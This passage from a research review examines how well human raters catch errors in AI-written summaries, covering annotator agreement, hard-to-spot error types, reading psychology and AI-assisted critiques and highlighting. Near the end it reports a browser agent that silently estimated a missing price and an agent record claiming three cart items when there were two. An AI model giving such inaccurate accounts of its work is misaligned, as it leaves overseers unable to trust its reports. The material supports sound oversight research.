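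Expertise doesn't remove this problem. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, mostly specialists in detecting such errors, labelled 660 model-written summaries. The source passages were short, mostly 106 to 380 words, but the researchers had chosen summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators could label an unsupported passage "benign" if outside knowledge or common sense made it acceptable, or "questionable" if people might disagree about how to classify it.

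Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either clearly faithful or clearly wrong. It fell to 0.58 when the questionable cases formed a separate category and the benign ones counted as faithful. Both figures are for labels the annotators gave after discussing their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

Discussion can correct oversights, since one annotator can show another a sentence they missed. Bao and colleagues encouraged people to keep their original answer if they were confident in it, but a persuasive annotator can still convince the others of a wrong answer. Agreement after a discussion therefore isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. This also applies to the experts in the story study, who began with 46% agreement and ended with 100%.

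Clearer rules can remove much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues called a sentence ambiguous only if it had several readings that would receive different labels. Fewer than 1% of sentences met that test, not counting the 9% or so that depend on outside knowledge. In one example, according to the source, there was a backlash in 2007 against a planned chemical plant, and the local government then moved the project. In the summary, the plant was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

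So most of the cases that look ambiguous may come from instructions that don't say how much outside knowledge to allow. Whole-summary labels make this omission costly. The summaries in Ding's collection average five sentences. If 9% of sentences need outside knowledge, spread evenly, the chance that a five-sentence summary contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 0.38.$$

Under the conjunctive rule, two raters who agree about every fact and differ only in how they treat outside knowledge could give opposite labels to more than a third of the summaries.

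Ding and colleagues took their documents from Bao's collection, but they dispute some of its labels. One document reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary changed this to Syrian airspace. All of Bao's annotators called this a clear error. Ding and colleagues consider it ambiguous, because "its" might not mean Turkey's. The annotators' interpretation seems more natural, which suggests that people can disagree about which cases are ambiguous even when the term is carefully defined.

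Two raters can disagree about an ambiguous case without either having made a mistake, so low agreement doesn't prove that the raters did poor work. A researcher who keeps only the cases on which everyone agrees may end up with an easier set of summaries than the one they meant to study.

### Consistent raters and accurate raters

Researchers often try to improve labels by selecting raters who agree with one another. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on Mechanical Turk. They began with 200 workers, each with over 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Nearly a third failed an attention check. After a test on three summaries and about an hour of further rating, 12 remained.

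These workers then rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. This measures coverage rather than faithfulness, and it doesn't require reading a source. Agreement among the eight who finished had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 among workers who hadn't gone through the selection. Low agreement had also helped to identify a careless worker earlier, whose scores matched nobody else's and who had submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article.

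But when the researchers compared a sample of the selected workers' scores with those of experts, the correlation was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' scores might have matched the experts' fairly well or tended in the opposite direction. Scores from a separate group of workers, recruited through a service that screens people for research, also had a correlation near zero with the experts' scores, although the two groups of workers' scores correlated significantly with each other.

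The selection therefore produced consistent raters but gave no good evidence that they were accurate. Agreement between the two groups doesn't show that they were accurate either, because both may have misunderstood the task in the same way. The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard, since their alpha was only 0.52.

Agreement between raters measures their consistency. To assess accuracy, a researcher needs evidence from outside the group, which can come from planted flaws or from a second group using a different method. A second group of this kind found the 25 unfaithful summaries that had gone unnoticed despite a kappa of 0.85.

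## What makes a flaw in a summary hard to find

The three annotators in Subbiah and colleagues' study seem to have missed mostly the same errors, so some errors are probably much easier to overlook than others. To learn what the easily missed ones have in common, researchers need a large collection of real errors, each with an explanation of what is wrong. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) built one in *FABLES* by having people check model-written summaries of books they had already read.

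### Errors found by people who had read the book

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 people who had recently read new books for pleasure, which avoided paying people to read them. They bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, which averaged 121,000 tokens. Nearly all were novels from 2023 or early 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised each book by merging summaries of smaller parts, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and quoted evidence where they could. Although the readers knew the books and could search the text, checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

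They called 77% of the claims faithful, 13% partly supported and 8% unfaithful. No more than five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims faithful, and Mixtral did worst, with 69%. These models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

The labels seem fairly reliable. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91% (kappa 0.62). In 46 cases, readers saw the same claim in two different summaries, and they always gave it the same label. Still, most labels depend on one person's knowledge of one book. The collection also contains only errors that someone noticed, so the ones that are hardest to find may be missing.

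The researchers sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject and by the reasoning needed to refute them. A claim could have more than one label, so the second column gives shares of labels.

| Subject of the claim | Share | Example | One passage refutes it | Refuting it takes indirect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 39% | Maggie has a brief affair with Danny (they are married) | 39% | 49% |
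| Event | 32% | Patricia confronts June (she never does) | 47% | 47% |
| Cause or effect | 11% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are meticulous (it is because he abused Lilly) | 31% | 61% |
| The book as a whole | 11% | The narrative is non-linear (it is largely linear) | 17% | 56% |
| Thoughts and feelings | 8% | Juniper admires Athena (nothing in the book shows this) | 42% | 50% |

Overall, 50% of the flawed claims needed indirect reasoning, where the reader had to combine several passages or argue that nothing in the book supported the claim. A single passage was enough for 37%. The rest depended on personal judgement or on facts from outside the book, such as its place in a series.

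These figures describe the errors and how readers refuted them. They don't show how often people miss each kind, because nobody gave the summaries to raters who hadn't read the books. The evidence that scattered evidence, invented events, broad claims and plausible inferences make flaws hard to find therefore comes from catalogues of errors. Psychologists have run experiments on how small substitutions, ease of reading and length affect detection, but they used trivia questions and short expository texts instead of summaries.

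### Evidence in several places

In a summary of *The Guest*, a thriller, Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. A reader objected that they have none. Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home, and although the book gives little of Alex's background, her life is clearly nothing like his. To refute the claim, a rater has to gather the book's details about each character and compare them. Looking up scenes with both characters might even make the claim seem right, since people who spend time together often bond.

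Another summary of the same book placed a gathering at Victor's house instead of Helen's, an error a rater can confirm by finding one scene.

A flaw in a summary is harder to find when a rater needs more passages to refute the claim. Suppose a rater has a 70% chance of finding and remembering each relevant passage, independently of the others. The chance of having all $k$ passages needed to refute a claim is then $0.7^k$, which is 70% for one passage, 49% for two and 34% for three. The 70% is invented, but the chance falls with each added passage for any figure between 0% and 100%.

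Claims about causes most often needed indirect reasoning to check. In one summary, the discovery of a love story makes a character called Jade curious about a house, but in the book the cause is a dream. A rater could find both the love story and Jade's curiosity in the book and would still have to work out whether one caused the other.

Finding the right passage isn't always enough to judge a claim. Kim and colleagues noticed that their readers' quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book. For instance, the claims name the characters, while the quoted passages often use only "he" or "she". A rater who found such a passage by searching might not realise that it settled the question.

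Some evidence suggests that indirect errors are harder for models to detect. On seven of the books, Claude 3 Opus accepted 28 unfaithful claims, and 75% of them needed indirect reasoning, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims in those books. With so few examples, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Events that never happened

*Yellowface* is a novel about a writer, June, who publishes another writer's manuscript. In one summary, the other writer's mother, Patricia, finds out and confronts June. According to the reader, Patricia never does. Someone who knows the novel can be sure of this, but no sentence states that the confrontation didn't happen, so a rater who hasn't read the novel has nothing to look up. For about 19% of the claims they rejected, Kim's readers objected that the book didn't support the claim, without pointing to anything that contradicted it.

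A rater can search for Patricia's name and read the scenes she is in. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the model is usually right. Suppose that 90% of the events in a model's summaries really are in the book, that each takes up one scene, and that the scene is equally likely to be anywhere. If a rater searches a fraction $f$ of the book without finding an event, the probability that it happened anyway is

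$$\frac{0.9\,(1-f)}{0.9\,(1-f) + 0.1}.$$

If 90% of the events in a model's summaries are real, and a rater has searched half the book for one of them without finding it, the probability that it is real is still 82%, so the rater would be right to go on believing the summary. The probability falls below 50% only after the rater has searched about 89% of the book, or 98% if 98% of the model's events are real. A more accurate model invents fewer events, but a rater has to search more of the book before suspecting any one of them.

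Raters who don't have time for that will miss invented events if they accept events they can't find, and will raise false alarms if they reject them. The crowd workers who checked hotel advertisements seem to have raised false alarms.

### Broad claims

One of Kim's readers had to find a quotation for the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism". The reader could tell immediately whether such claims were true, but struggled to prove it because themes were more often implicit than explicit. Another reader could have cited 20 or 30 quotations for a single general statement. A third said that an accurate citation for claims about style and intent would be the whole book.

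People who know a book can easily judge broad claims about it, but they find it hard to document their judgments. Only 17% of the unfaithful claims about a book as a whole could be refuted with one passage, the lowest share for any kind of claim. A rater who hasn't read the book would have to read a great deal of it to judge such a claim or document the judgment.

Some statements are so general that they could hardly be wrong. Readers complained of vague or generic claims in 38% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, but in none of those by Claude 3 Opus. When a summariser replaces an uncertain plot point with "the characters face difficult choices", the rater can't object to it, but the user learns almost nothing from it.

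Researchers sometimes exclude commentary from checking. Subbiah and colleagues told their annotators to ignore, for example, a sentence about a story reflecting the enduring bonds of friendship. This was a sensible way to make the labels more consistent, but it meant that a wrong interpretation of a story would not have counted as an error.

### Plausible inferences

In one of the short stories in that study, a rescue team hears a voice on the radio, and the members look at each other just as the radio comes to life again. In the summary, the radio comes to life again when the team is about to leave. Nothing in the story suggests they were leaving, but a rescue team might do that at such a moment. Only the group that worked with suggestions from GPT-4 caught the error.

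A reader who expects a story to develop in a certain way may make the same inference as the model, and then the summary will seem right. In another story, the narrator speaks to their dead mother, whose ghost calls them a brat. The narrator replies, "At least you won't hurt me or Hector anymore." All three models described the conversation as comforting or fondly nostalgic, as a visit to a mother's grave usually would be. Comparing the three summaries wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

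Summaries of factual articles can also contain wrong inferences. Ding and colleagues give an example from a report on a golf tournament in which players hit five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas hit two of them. According to the summary, Villegas tied the record by scoring two. A rater who looks for the record and the two shots will find both in the article, because the error is in how the summary connects them.

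Readers can also disagree about whether an inference goes too far. A summary of *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel, described a soldier called Forest as torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past actions. The reader didn't think Forest made any real effort to confront them. Another reader might think he did. About 7% of the unfaithful claims in Kim's collection needed a subjective judgement like this.

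### Small substitutions

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. In their experiments, people missed such substitutions between a third and half of the time in questions, and about a quarter of the time in statements they had to check.

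Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, set out the best-supported explanation. People first check whether a question roughly fits what they know, and look closely only if something seems wrong. A question about the animals Moses took on the ark passes the first check because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who receive commands from God, in stories that involve water. People notice the error if the name is Nixon instead. Hsu and Kaiser, in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, describe a related and common view, that people miss the error because they build the meaning from what they expect instead of from the words they read. The illusion persists even when people are warned that a text may contain such errors, and even when their task is to find them.

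Summaries contain similar errors. In one from Kim's collection, Phillip Hardwicke turns out to be alive, but in the book it is Bella Hardwicke. The surname and the surprise are both correct. The flaw about Azerbaijan planted in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues is similar. It replaced the police service with judges in a list of those who prevent crime, and the unaided rater missed the change.

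But people catch many small substitutions. In one of the short stories, a traveller trades a gold coin for three silver ones, but the summary has 15. All three annotators noticed the error, as did the two other groups that checked the summary. The rater in Saunders's experiment who wrote "father, not mother" also caught a one-word change.

One reason may be that a rater can look things up. In the Moses experiments, people compared the question with their memory of a familiar story. A rater who reads the source once and then judges the summary from memory is in a similar position, but one who finds each name and number in the source relies much less on a rough match. The Moses illusion is therefore better evidence about quick checks than about careful ones.

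### Text that is easy to read

Model-written summaries are usually fluent, and fluent text may be easier to believe. Song and Schwarz tested a version of this idea by asking 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, when the biblical story is about Noah. The students read the question in either clear black Arial or a grey script that was harder to read, and the instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer. Fifteen of the 17 students who saw the clear font answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who saw the difficult one.

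The difficult font also made students worse at answering a question that contained no error, which asked them to name the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the clear font, 15 of 17 correctly answered Switzerland, but in the difficult font only 8 of 15 did. Song and Schwarz concluded that when reading is hard, people trust their first answer less, whether it is right or wrong. For a rater, that would mean finding more errors but also rejecting more good sentences.

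In a second experiment, 60 students were asked what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (the man swallowed was Jonah). The share who answered with a fish or a whale fell from 47% in the clear font to 23% in the difficult one. The effect on the Switzerland question was smaller this time and could have been due to chance.

These experiments are small and test fonts, and reading a grey script is different from reading clumsy prose. They make it plausible that errors are harder to notice in polished writing, but a direct test would give raters smooth and awkward versions of the same summary, with the same errors in each.

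### Contradictions in plain view

People can feel that they have understood a text without noticing that it contradicts itself. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested this with 94 psychology students. Each student read three short texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. The students had to look for contradictions and could take as long as they liked. An experimenter had already shown them two examples in a practice text.

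Half of the students read each paragraph alone, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs. The researchers also varied how the last sentence presented the contradiction. In a text about politics, the second-to-last sentence stated that polls showed people often changed which parties and candidates they supported. One version of the last sentence then explained "this stability" in voters' opinions, as if the text had already mentioned it. Another presented the stability as a new conclusion, ending "thus stabilizing political opinions". These are the shares of students who missed the contradiction, calculated from the published counts, along with the shares who missed it and still rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4.

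| | Contradiction presented as already known | Contradiction presented as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 11% missed it, 6% confidently | 32% missed it, 15% confidently |
| Three paragraphs | 36% missed it, 23% confidently | 62% missed it, 51% confidently |

Glenberg and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to how people connect sentences. When a sentence refers to something as already known, readers look for it in what they have read and may notice that it doesn't match. If the sentence presents the information as new, they add it without comparing it with anything.

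In the Moses illusion, readers miss a false name even though the question presents it as known information. This is consistent with the result above if readers do compare known information with their memory, but only roughly. Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass, while stability is the opposite of erratic change, so readers notice the error. An invented event in a summary might escape notice for a different reason, because readers take it as new information and never compare it with their memory. This is a guess, since both experiments used other kinds of text.

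Raters who miss an error but feel sure they understood the text are a problem for oversight because they have no reason to go back to the source. In two earlier, unpublished experiments, Glenberg and colleagues gave readers a 1,600-word text in which a late sentence contradicted what the earlier part implied. Over 90% of readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood the passage that contained it. In the second experiment, the researchers interviewed the readers afterwards, and none had noticed the contradiction. Later research found that people's confidence that they understood a text was generally a poor guide to how well they did on a test about it.

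### Length and interpretation

The contradiction in Glenberg's experiment was always between the last two sentences, so students could find it without the two introductory paragraphs. Yet adding those paragraphs raised the miss rate from 11% to 36% in one version and from 32% to 62% in the other. Extra text can therefore make an error harder to find even when readers don't need to search that text for evidence. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a reader with more ideas in mind can connect a new sentence to more of them, and some of those connections don't expose the conflict. Tiredness or wandering attention could also explain the increase.

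A rater checking a summary of a novel also has to find the relevant scene. The novel's length means more text to look through, more scenes that resemble the right one, and more time to forget what an early chapter established.

Errors can also be hard to find because the text needs interpretation, even when it is short. In one of the stories that Subbiah and colleagues used, the narrator asks a woman to be their valentine, she agrees, and the narrator says, "Her heart was mine". The narrator then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat. The summary describes the story as being about someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The annotators missed this error, although the ending is explicit and they could read the whole story in a few minutes. To catch it, they would have had to reinterpret the opening in light of the ending.

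The two difficulties need different remedies. A tool that finds relevant passages could save a rater hours with a novel, but it would be much less useful for the valentine story, because the rater can already see every sentence and has misunderstood one.

Comparing studies of novels with studies of one-page stories can't show how much each difficulty contributes, because the studies use different raters, models and definitions of an error. A cleaner test would present a short story both alone and within a long collection, keep the same error in its summary, and compare how often raters find it.

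### Omissions, order and emphasis

Checking a summary's claims can't reveal what it omits. But Kim's readers also wrote a general comment on each summary, and the researchers sorted the omissions mentioned in those comments into five types. The ranges run from the least affected of the five models to the most affected.

| Type of omission | Summaries affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 33% to 65% | The main character sneaks into a club by posing as a child's nanny |
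| Details | 17% to 38% | A mysterious correspondent and the heroine's rival are the same person |
| Characters | 4% to 23% | Three principal antagonists |
| Relationships | 8% to 15% | Clover and the Desert King are mates |
| Themes | 4% to 19% | Water, pools and beaches as recurring metaphors |

Readers mentioned omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, about 78%, but readers found omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's, a difference that a faithfulness score alone would not have shown. These omission rates are probably underestimates, because the readers didn't try to list everything that was missing.

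The second example in the table, from *Divine Rivals*, shows how much one omission can matter. The heroine falls in love through letters without knowing that her correspondent is her rival at the newspaper. A summary that described the rivalry and the letters but left out the connection would lose much of the plot without containing a false sentence. A rater who hadn't read the book would have no reason to suspect that the correspondent and the rival were the same man.

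Claim-by-claim checking can also miss errors of order. Readers reported problems with chronology in 33% to 62% of summaries, depending on the model. One summary of a romance mentioned the main couple's marriage too early, although they marry at the end of the book. The claim that they marry is faithful on its own, so a rater who judges claims one at a time may not notice that it is out of order.

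Emphasis is even harder to judge, because a reader has to decide how much space each part of a book deserves. Kim and colleagues found that at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus (about five) and 8% of those by GPT-4 Turbo (about two) gave too much weight to the end of the book. One reader thought a summary focused disproportionately on the epilogue. The researchers suspected that the two models had trouble processing long inputs, because they received up to 180,000 and 100,000 tokens at a time, while the others worked from passages of about 2,000. But these counts are small, and readers made similar complaints about two of the other models.

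The pages after the end of a story caused stranger errors. One fantasy romance listed the author's social media accounts at the back. GPT-4 Turbo's summary invented a second plot, with an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and a political activist on Twitter, and a discussion of authenticity in the digital age. The reader pointed out that the story isn't set in the modern world. Anyone who had read a chapter would have noticed the error, but the summary presented the invented plot as a deliberate parallel to the real one, so someone who knew only the summary could have believed the book had both.

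### Conclusions broader than the research

Summaries of research can mislead through changes that look like ordinary rewording. One medical abstract reported that a procedure for patients with dangerously poor blood flow to a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". A summary by the model DeepSeek changed this to "is a safe and effective treatment option". A rater who searches the abstract for the procedure will find a sentence with nearly the same words, but the summary has turned a report of what happened to the patients in one study into what reads like advice about future ones.

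Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models:

- A statement about particular patients or quantities becomes one about a whole category, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

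Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. Between 46% and 93% of the summaries that ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek wrote of them did, depending on the model and the instructions. For Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the range was 24% to 40%. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common for most of the models tested with that instruction, and roughly doubled their odds overall.

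The researchers also compared model-written summaries of 100 full medical papers with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the papers. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

The method behind these percentages counts changes in grammar, including harmless ones, so the percentages aren't rates of serious error. For example, "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower rate of some cancers became "is associated with", and few people would object. But some changes remove limits that matter to a doctor. One abstract reported that, over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. Llama 3.3's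 summary just described dulaglutide as an effective and safe option for young people with the disease. To notice this, a rater has to ask what is missing from a sentence that is otherwise close to the source.

People make the same kind of mistake. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, a news report on this research, says that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The study did cover all three models and 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts used only 600 of them, none by Llama. The fivefold figure is also an odds ratio, and when an outcome is common, five times the odds means well under five times as likely, though the paper itself uses the looser wording. Uwe Peters told the site that generalisation "can seem benign,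 or even helpful" until you realise the meaning has changed.

Readers also differ in how broadly they take such sentences. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 432 people in three forms: a general present-tense statement, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They rated the general form about a third of a point higher than the others. Psychologists rated the general statements about 0.3 points lower than people without advanced degrees did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower.

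An expert rater could therefore read "is a safe and effective treatment" as shorthand for the result of one trial and see nothing wrong, while a patient reads it as a promise. On the same survey, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored higher than laypeople. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain general statement 52% of the time. Only 6% of people chose it, and most preferred "this study suggests".

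A summary can overstate a result slightly or a great deal, so a yes-or-no label suits these flaws badly. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a framework for detecting exaggeration in scientific papers, uses a continuous score for how far a claim's wording goes beyond the evidence. Its categories include "partially overstated", for claims that the evidence supports only in part. Raters with only two labels have to decide for themselves how much overstatement counts as a flaw, and they may decide differently.

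### Whether the remaining errors are subtler

If newer models mostly stop making obvious mistakes, the errors that remain should be harder to find. Subbiah and colleagues saw signs of this in summaries of short stories. They called an unfaithful summary easy if all three annotators had rejected the same sentence, and hard if only two had. The older models produced nine easy summaries and six hard ones, while the newer models produced five easy and 15 hard.

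The numbers are small, and the two groups of models summarised different stories. The stories given to the newer models averaged 849 words, compared with 610 for the older models, so length may explain part of the difference. All of these models are now old.

Kim's collection gives mixed evidence on whether more faithful models make subtler errors. Indirect reasoning was needed to refute 68% of GPT-4's unfaithful claims and 63% of GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 and 49% for Mixtral, the two least faithful models. But for Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the five, it was only 25%, and a single passage was enough to refute most of its other unfaithful claims. The Opus figure comes from just 12 claims, so it doesn't rule out a trend towards subtler errors, though it doesn't support one.

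Errors may become harder to find because they are rarer. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues checked, about one sentence in seven was a fabrication or contradiction, but in GPT-5's summaries it was about one in 17. Even if the errors are no subtler, a rater has to check more than twice as many sentences to find each error.

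## Helping readers find flaws

Many flaws in summaries are easy to recognise once someone points them out, so an AI system may help raters by suggesting where to look. Saunders and colleagues tested this by showing raters critiques written by a language model, and the share of planted flaws that raters found rose from 27% to 45%. Researchers have since tried other kinds of help with long documents, such as quoting the relevant passages. People usually work faster with such help, but they don't always find more errors, and they sometimes accept the AI's mistakes.

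### Eight suggested critiques

Assisted raters did the same task as unaided raters but also saw up to eight critiques written by a model. The researchers generated these critiques with different amounts of randomness, removed duplicates and sorted the rest by score. The same model produced the scores, which predicted whether a person would find each critique valid and helpful. Raters could see the scores. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, though they edited only about 15% of those they adopted.

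| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which raters reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average score for model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The increase from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. However, assisted raters still missed 55% of the planted flaws.

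Hiring a second rater might have helped about as much as the assistance did. In the earlier illustration, two unaided raters together found 47% of flaws if all flaws were equally hard to find, and 39% if half were impossible for anyone to find. But a second rater would double the labour, whereas the assistance added almost no time. Assisted raters were slightly slower only because they wrote more critiques, each of which was associated with about an extra minute.

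The share of valid critiques barely changed, which suggests that raters weren't adopting suggestions blindly. But because they reported more critiques, they also reported more invalid ones. The published figures imply a rise from about 0.23 invalid critiques per misleading summary to about 0.39.

Precision may also have been lower on better summaries. Every misleading summary had at least one real flaw, but the critic had to write something even about a perfect summary. Some of the increase from 54% to 78% may therefore come from false alarms.

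### What the critic had learned to notice

Most of the extra critiques concerned minor errors or missing content, although raters also found more major errors and more inaccuracies. The model's critiques could be trivial. In one random example, the summary explained why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, had called for a more limited view of human rights, and all five critiques were about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Two proposed a wrong correction, such as adding an "l", and the scores correctly ranked these two lowest. But a rater would still have learned nothing about whether the summary gave Pompeo's reasons correctly.

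Another summary described measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. According to one critique, the summary claimed that a Navy ship was moving people away from places with many infections, which the article doesn't say. This critique scored 0.78, while another, which called the last sentence irrelevant, scored 0.89. People accepted both, but the unsupported claim about the ship seems the more serious flaw. The score predicted only whether people would accept a critique, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that it favoured nit-picking over severe flaws.

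The critic learned by imitating critiques written by the same group of contractors it was now helping. Saunders and colleagues describe the experiment as using a model to make these raters more careful, and say the model was unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. The result shows that a model can point out flaws that people are able to notice. It is weaker evidence that a model could reveal flaws that the whole group tends to miss, which adding more raters wouldn't reveal either.

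### Fewer critiques, quotations and comparisons

In an earlier version of the experiment, some raters saw four critiques instead of eight.

| AI critiques shown | Minutes per task | Critiques reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 |

Raters with four critiques may have been faster than unaided ones, but the difference is within the margin of error. Going from four critiques to eight added nearly as many reports as the first four had, so a longer list might have helped more. But these counts include invalid reports, and a longer list would probably contain more weak suggestions.

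The researchers also trained the model to support its critiques with quotations. Clicking on a critique highlighted the quotation in the text, and a button scrolled to it. The quotations saved raters a little under a minute per task but did not help them find more flaws. A much simpler program, which highlighted the longest runs of words that the critique shared with the text, saved almost as much time.

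The experiment on comparing summaries, which the researchers later dropped, had less encouraging results. Critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries faster. Human-written critiques also made their choices significantly more accurate, measured against the combined verdict of five unaided raters, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough that they could be noise. The experiment therefore didn't establish that model-written critiques improve comparisons for RLHF, although a rater who finds more flaws in each summary should in principle make better ones.

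### Pointing to the evidence

A tool can highlight the parts of the source that match a claim and leave the judgement to the rater, whereas a critique asserts that something is wrong. Krishna and colleagues tested highlighting on story summaries with planted errors. They gave raters no highlights, automatic highlights, or highlights the researchers had chosen by hand. The automatic method was the best of eight they had compared, but its top three sentences included the right one only 61% of the time.

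| Highlights | Correct judgements | Median seconds per clause | Median seconds, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 | 116 |
| Automatic | 92% | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40 | 60 |

The highlights saved time at first, but not once raters were familiar with the story. Even highlights chosen by the researchers didn't improve accuracy, though accuracy was 93%, which left little room for improvement.

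Krishna and colleagues also asked five raters about using highlights to check model-written summaries. The raters found them most useful when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source closely. When a claim was wrong, there was often no matching passage, and they had to search the rest of the source before rejecting it. Some highlighted passages also didn't identify the character they were about. Three of the five said the highlights weren't enough without reading the whole document, and the other two said the highlights were sometimes enough for the stories.

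The researchers recommend telling raters to read the whole source rather than rely on highlights alone, which could bias them. For a novel, this would take the 12 hours that the highlights were meant to save.

People like seeing the evidence, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about long documents and rated the usefulness of one tool's quoted evidence at an average of 4.75 out of 5. When a tool showed no evidence or too little, they often went back to keyword searches. For example, one passage from a police report named an officer and mentioned details of the use of force, but did not make clear whether that officer had used force.

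*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers can open in stages, first to see an excerpt and then evidence from the works it cites. With these citations, readers revised AI-written claims substantially better than with a tool for chatting about the papers, and with similar effort.

The clearest gains with long documents come from a trial in which people knew exactly what to look for. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students had ten minutes per debt-collection case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. The case files averaged about 55 pages. Half of the students also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than the other half.

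The students improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. For example, errors about how much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell from about 14% of decisions to 5%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For most requirements, the number of real defects students caught changed by only one or two cases. An exception was the requirement that the amount requested match the original complaint, where students caught 61% of 18 defects without help and 94% with it.

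This is encouraging for checking claims against long sources, but it doesn't show that quotations alone would have helped. Every assisted student also saw the AI system's recommendation. These recommendations were nearly as accurate as the assisted students' decisions, so students could have gained a lot just by following them. Like a QuALITY question, the list of requirements told students what to look for, whereas a person rating a summary has to work that out alone.

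Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Highlighting the evidence for each claim can't reveal an omission. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a display that can reveal some omissions in summaries of many documents. It places similar documents close together on a map and puts each summary sentence near the documents that best match it. If a group of documents has no sentence nearby, the summary may have left out a whole topic. In one example, the documents about dark matter and a type of jet engine were far from every sentence.

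In their user study, people were more accurate with this map than with an ordinary list. They were also more accurate than with the list when they used a second layout, which arranged documents by how they related to the summary. All three displays linked claims to the same evidence, so the arrangement itself seems to have helped. The gains were clearest on tasks about which documents were relevant. The map is less likely to reveal that a summary has left out one sentence from a document, such as the ban on maintenance vehicles in the footbridge example.

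### A clearer display and more confidence

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show that a display can make checking easier without helping people catch more errors. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of an AI agent that used a web browser.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, which listed its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the record's statement that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

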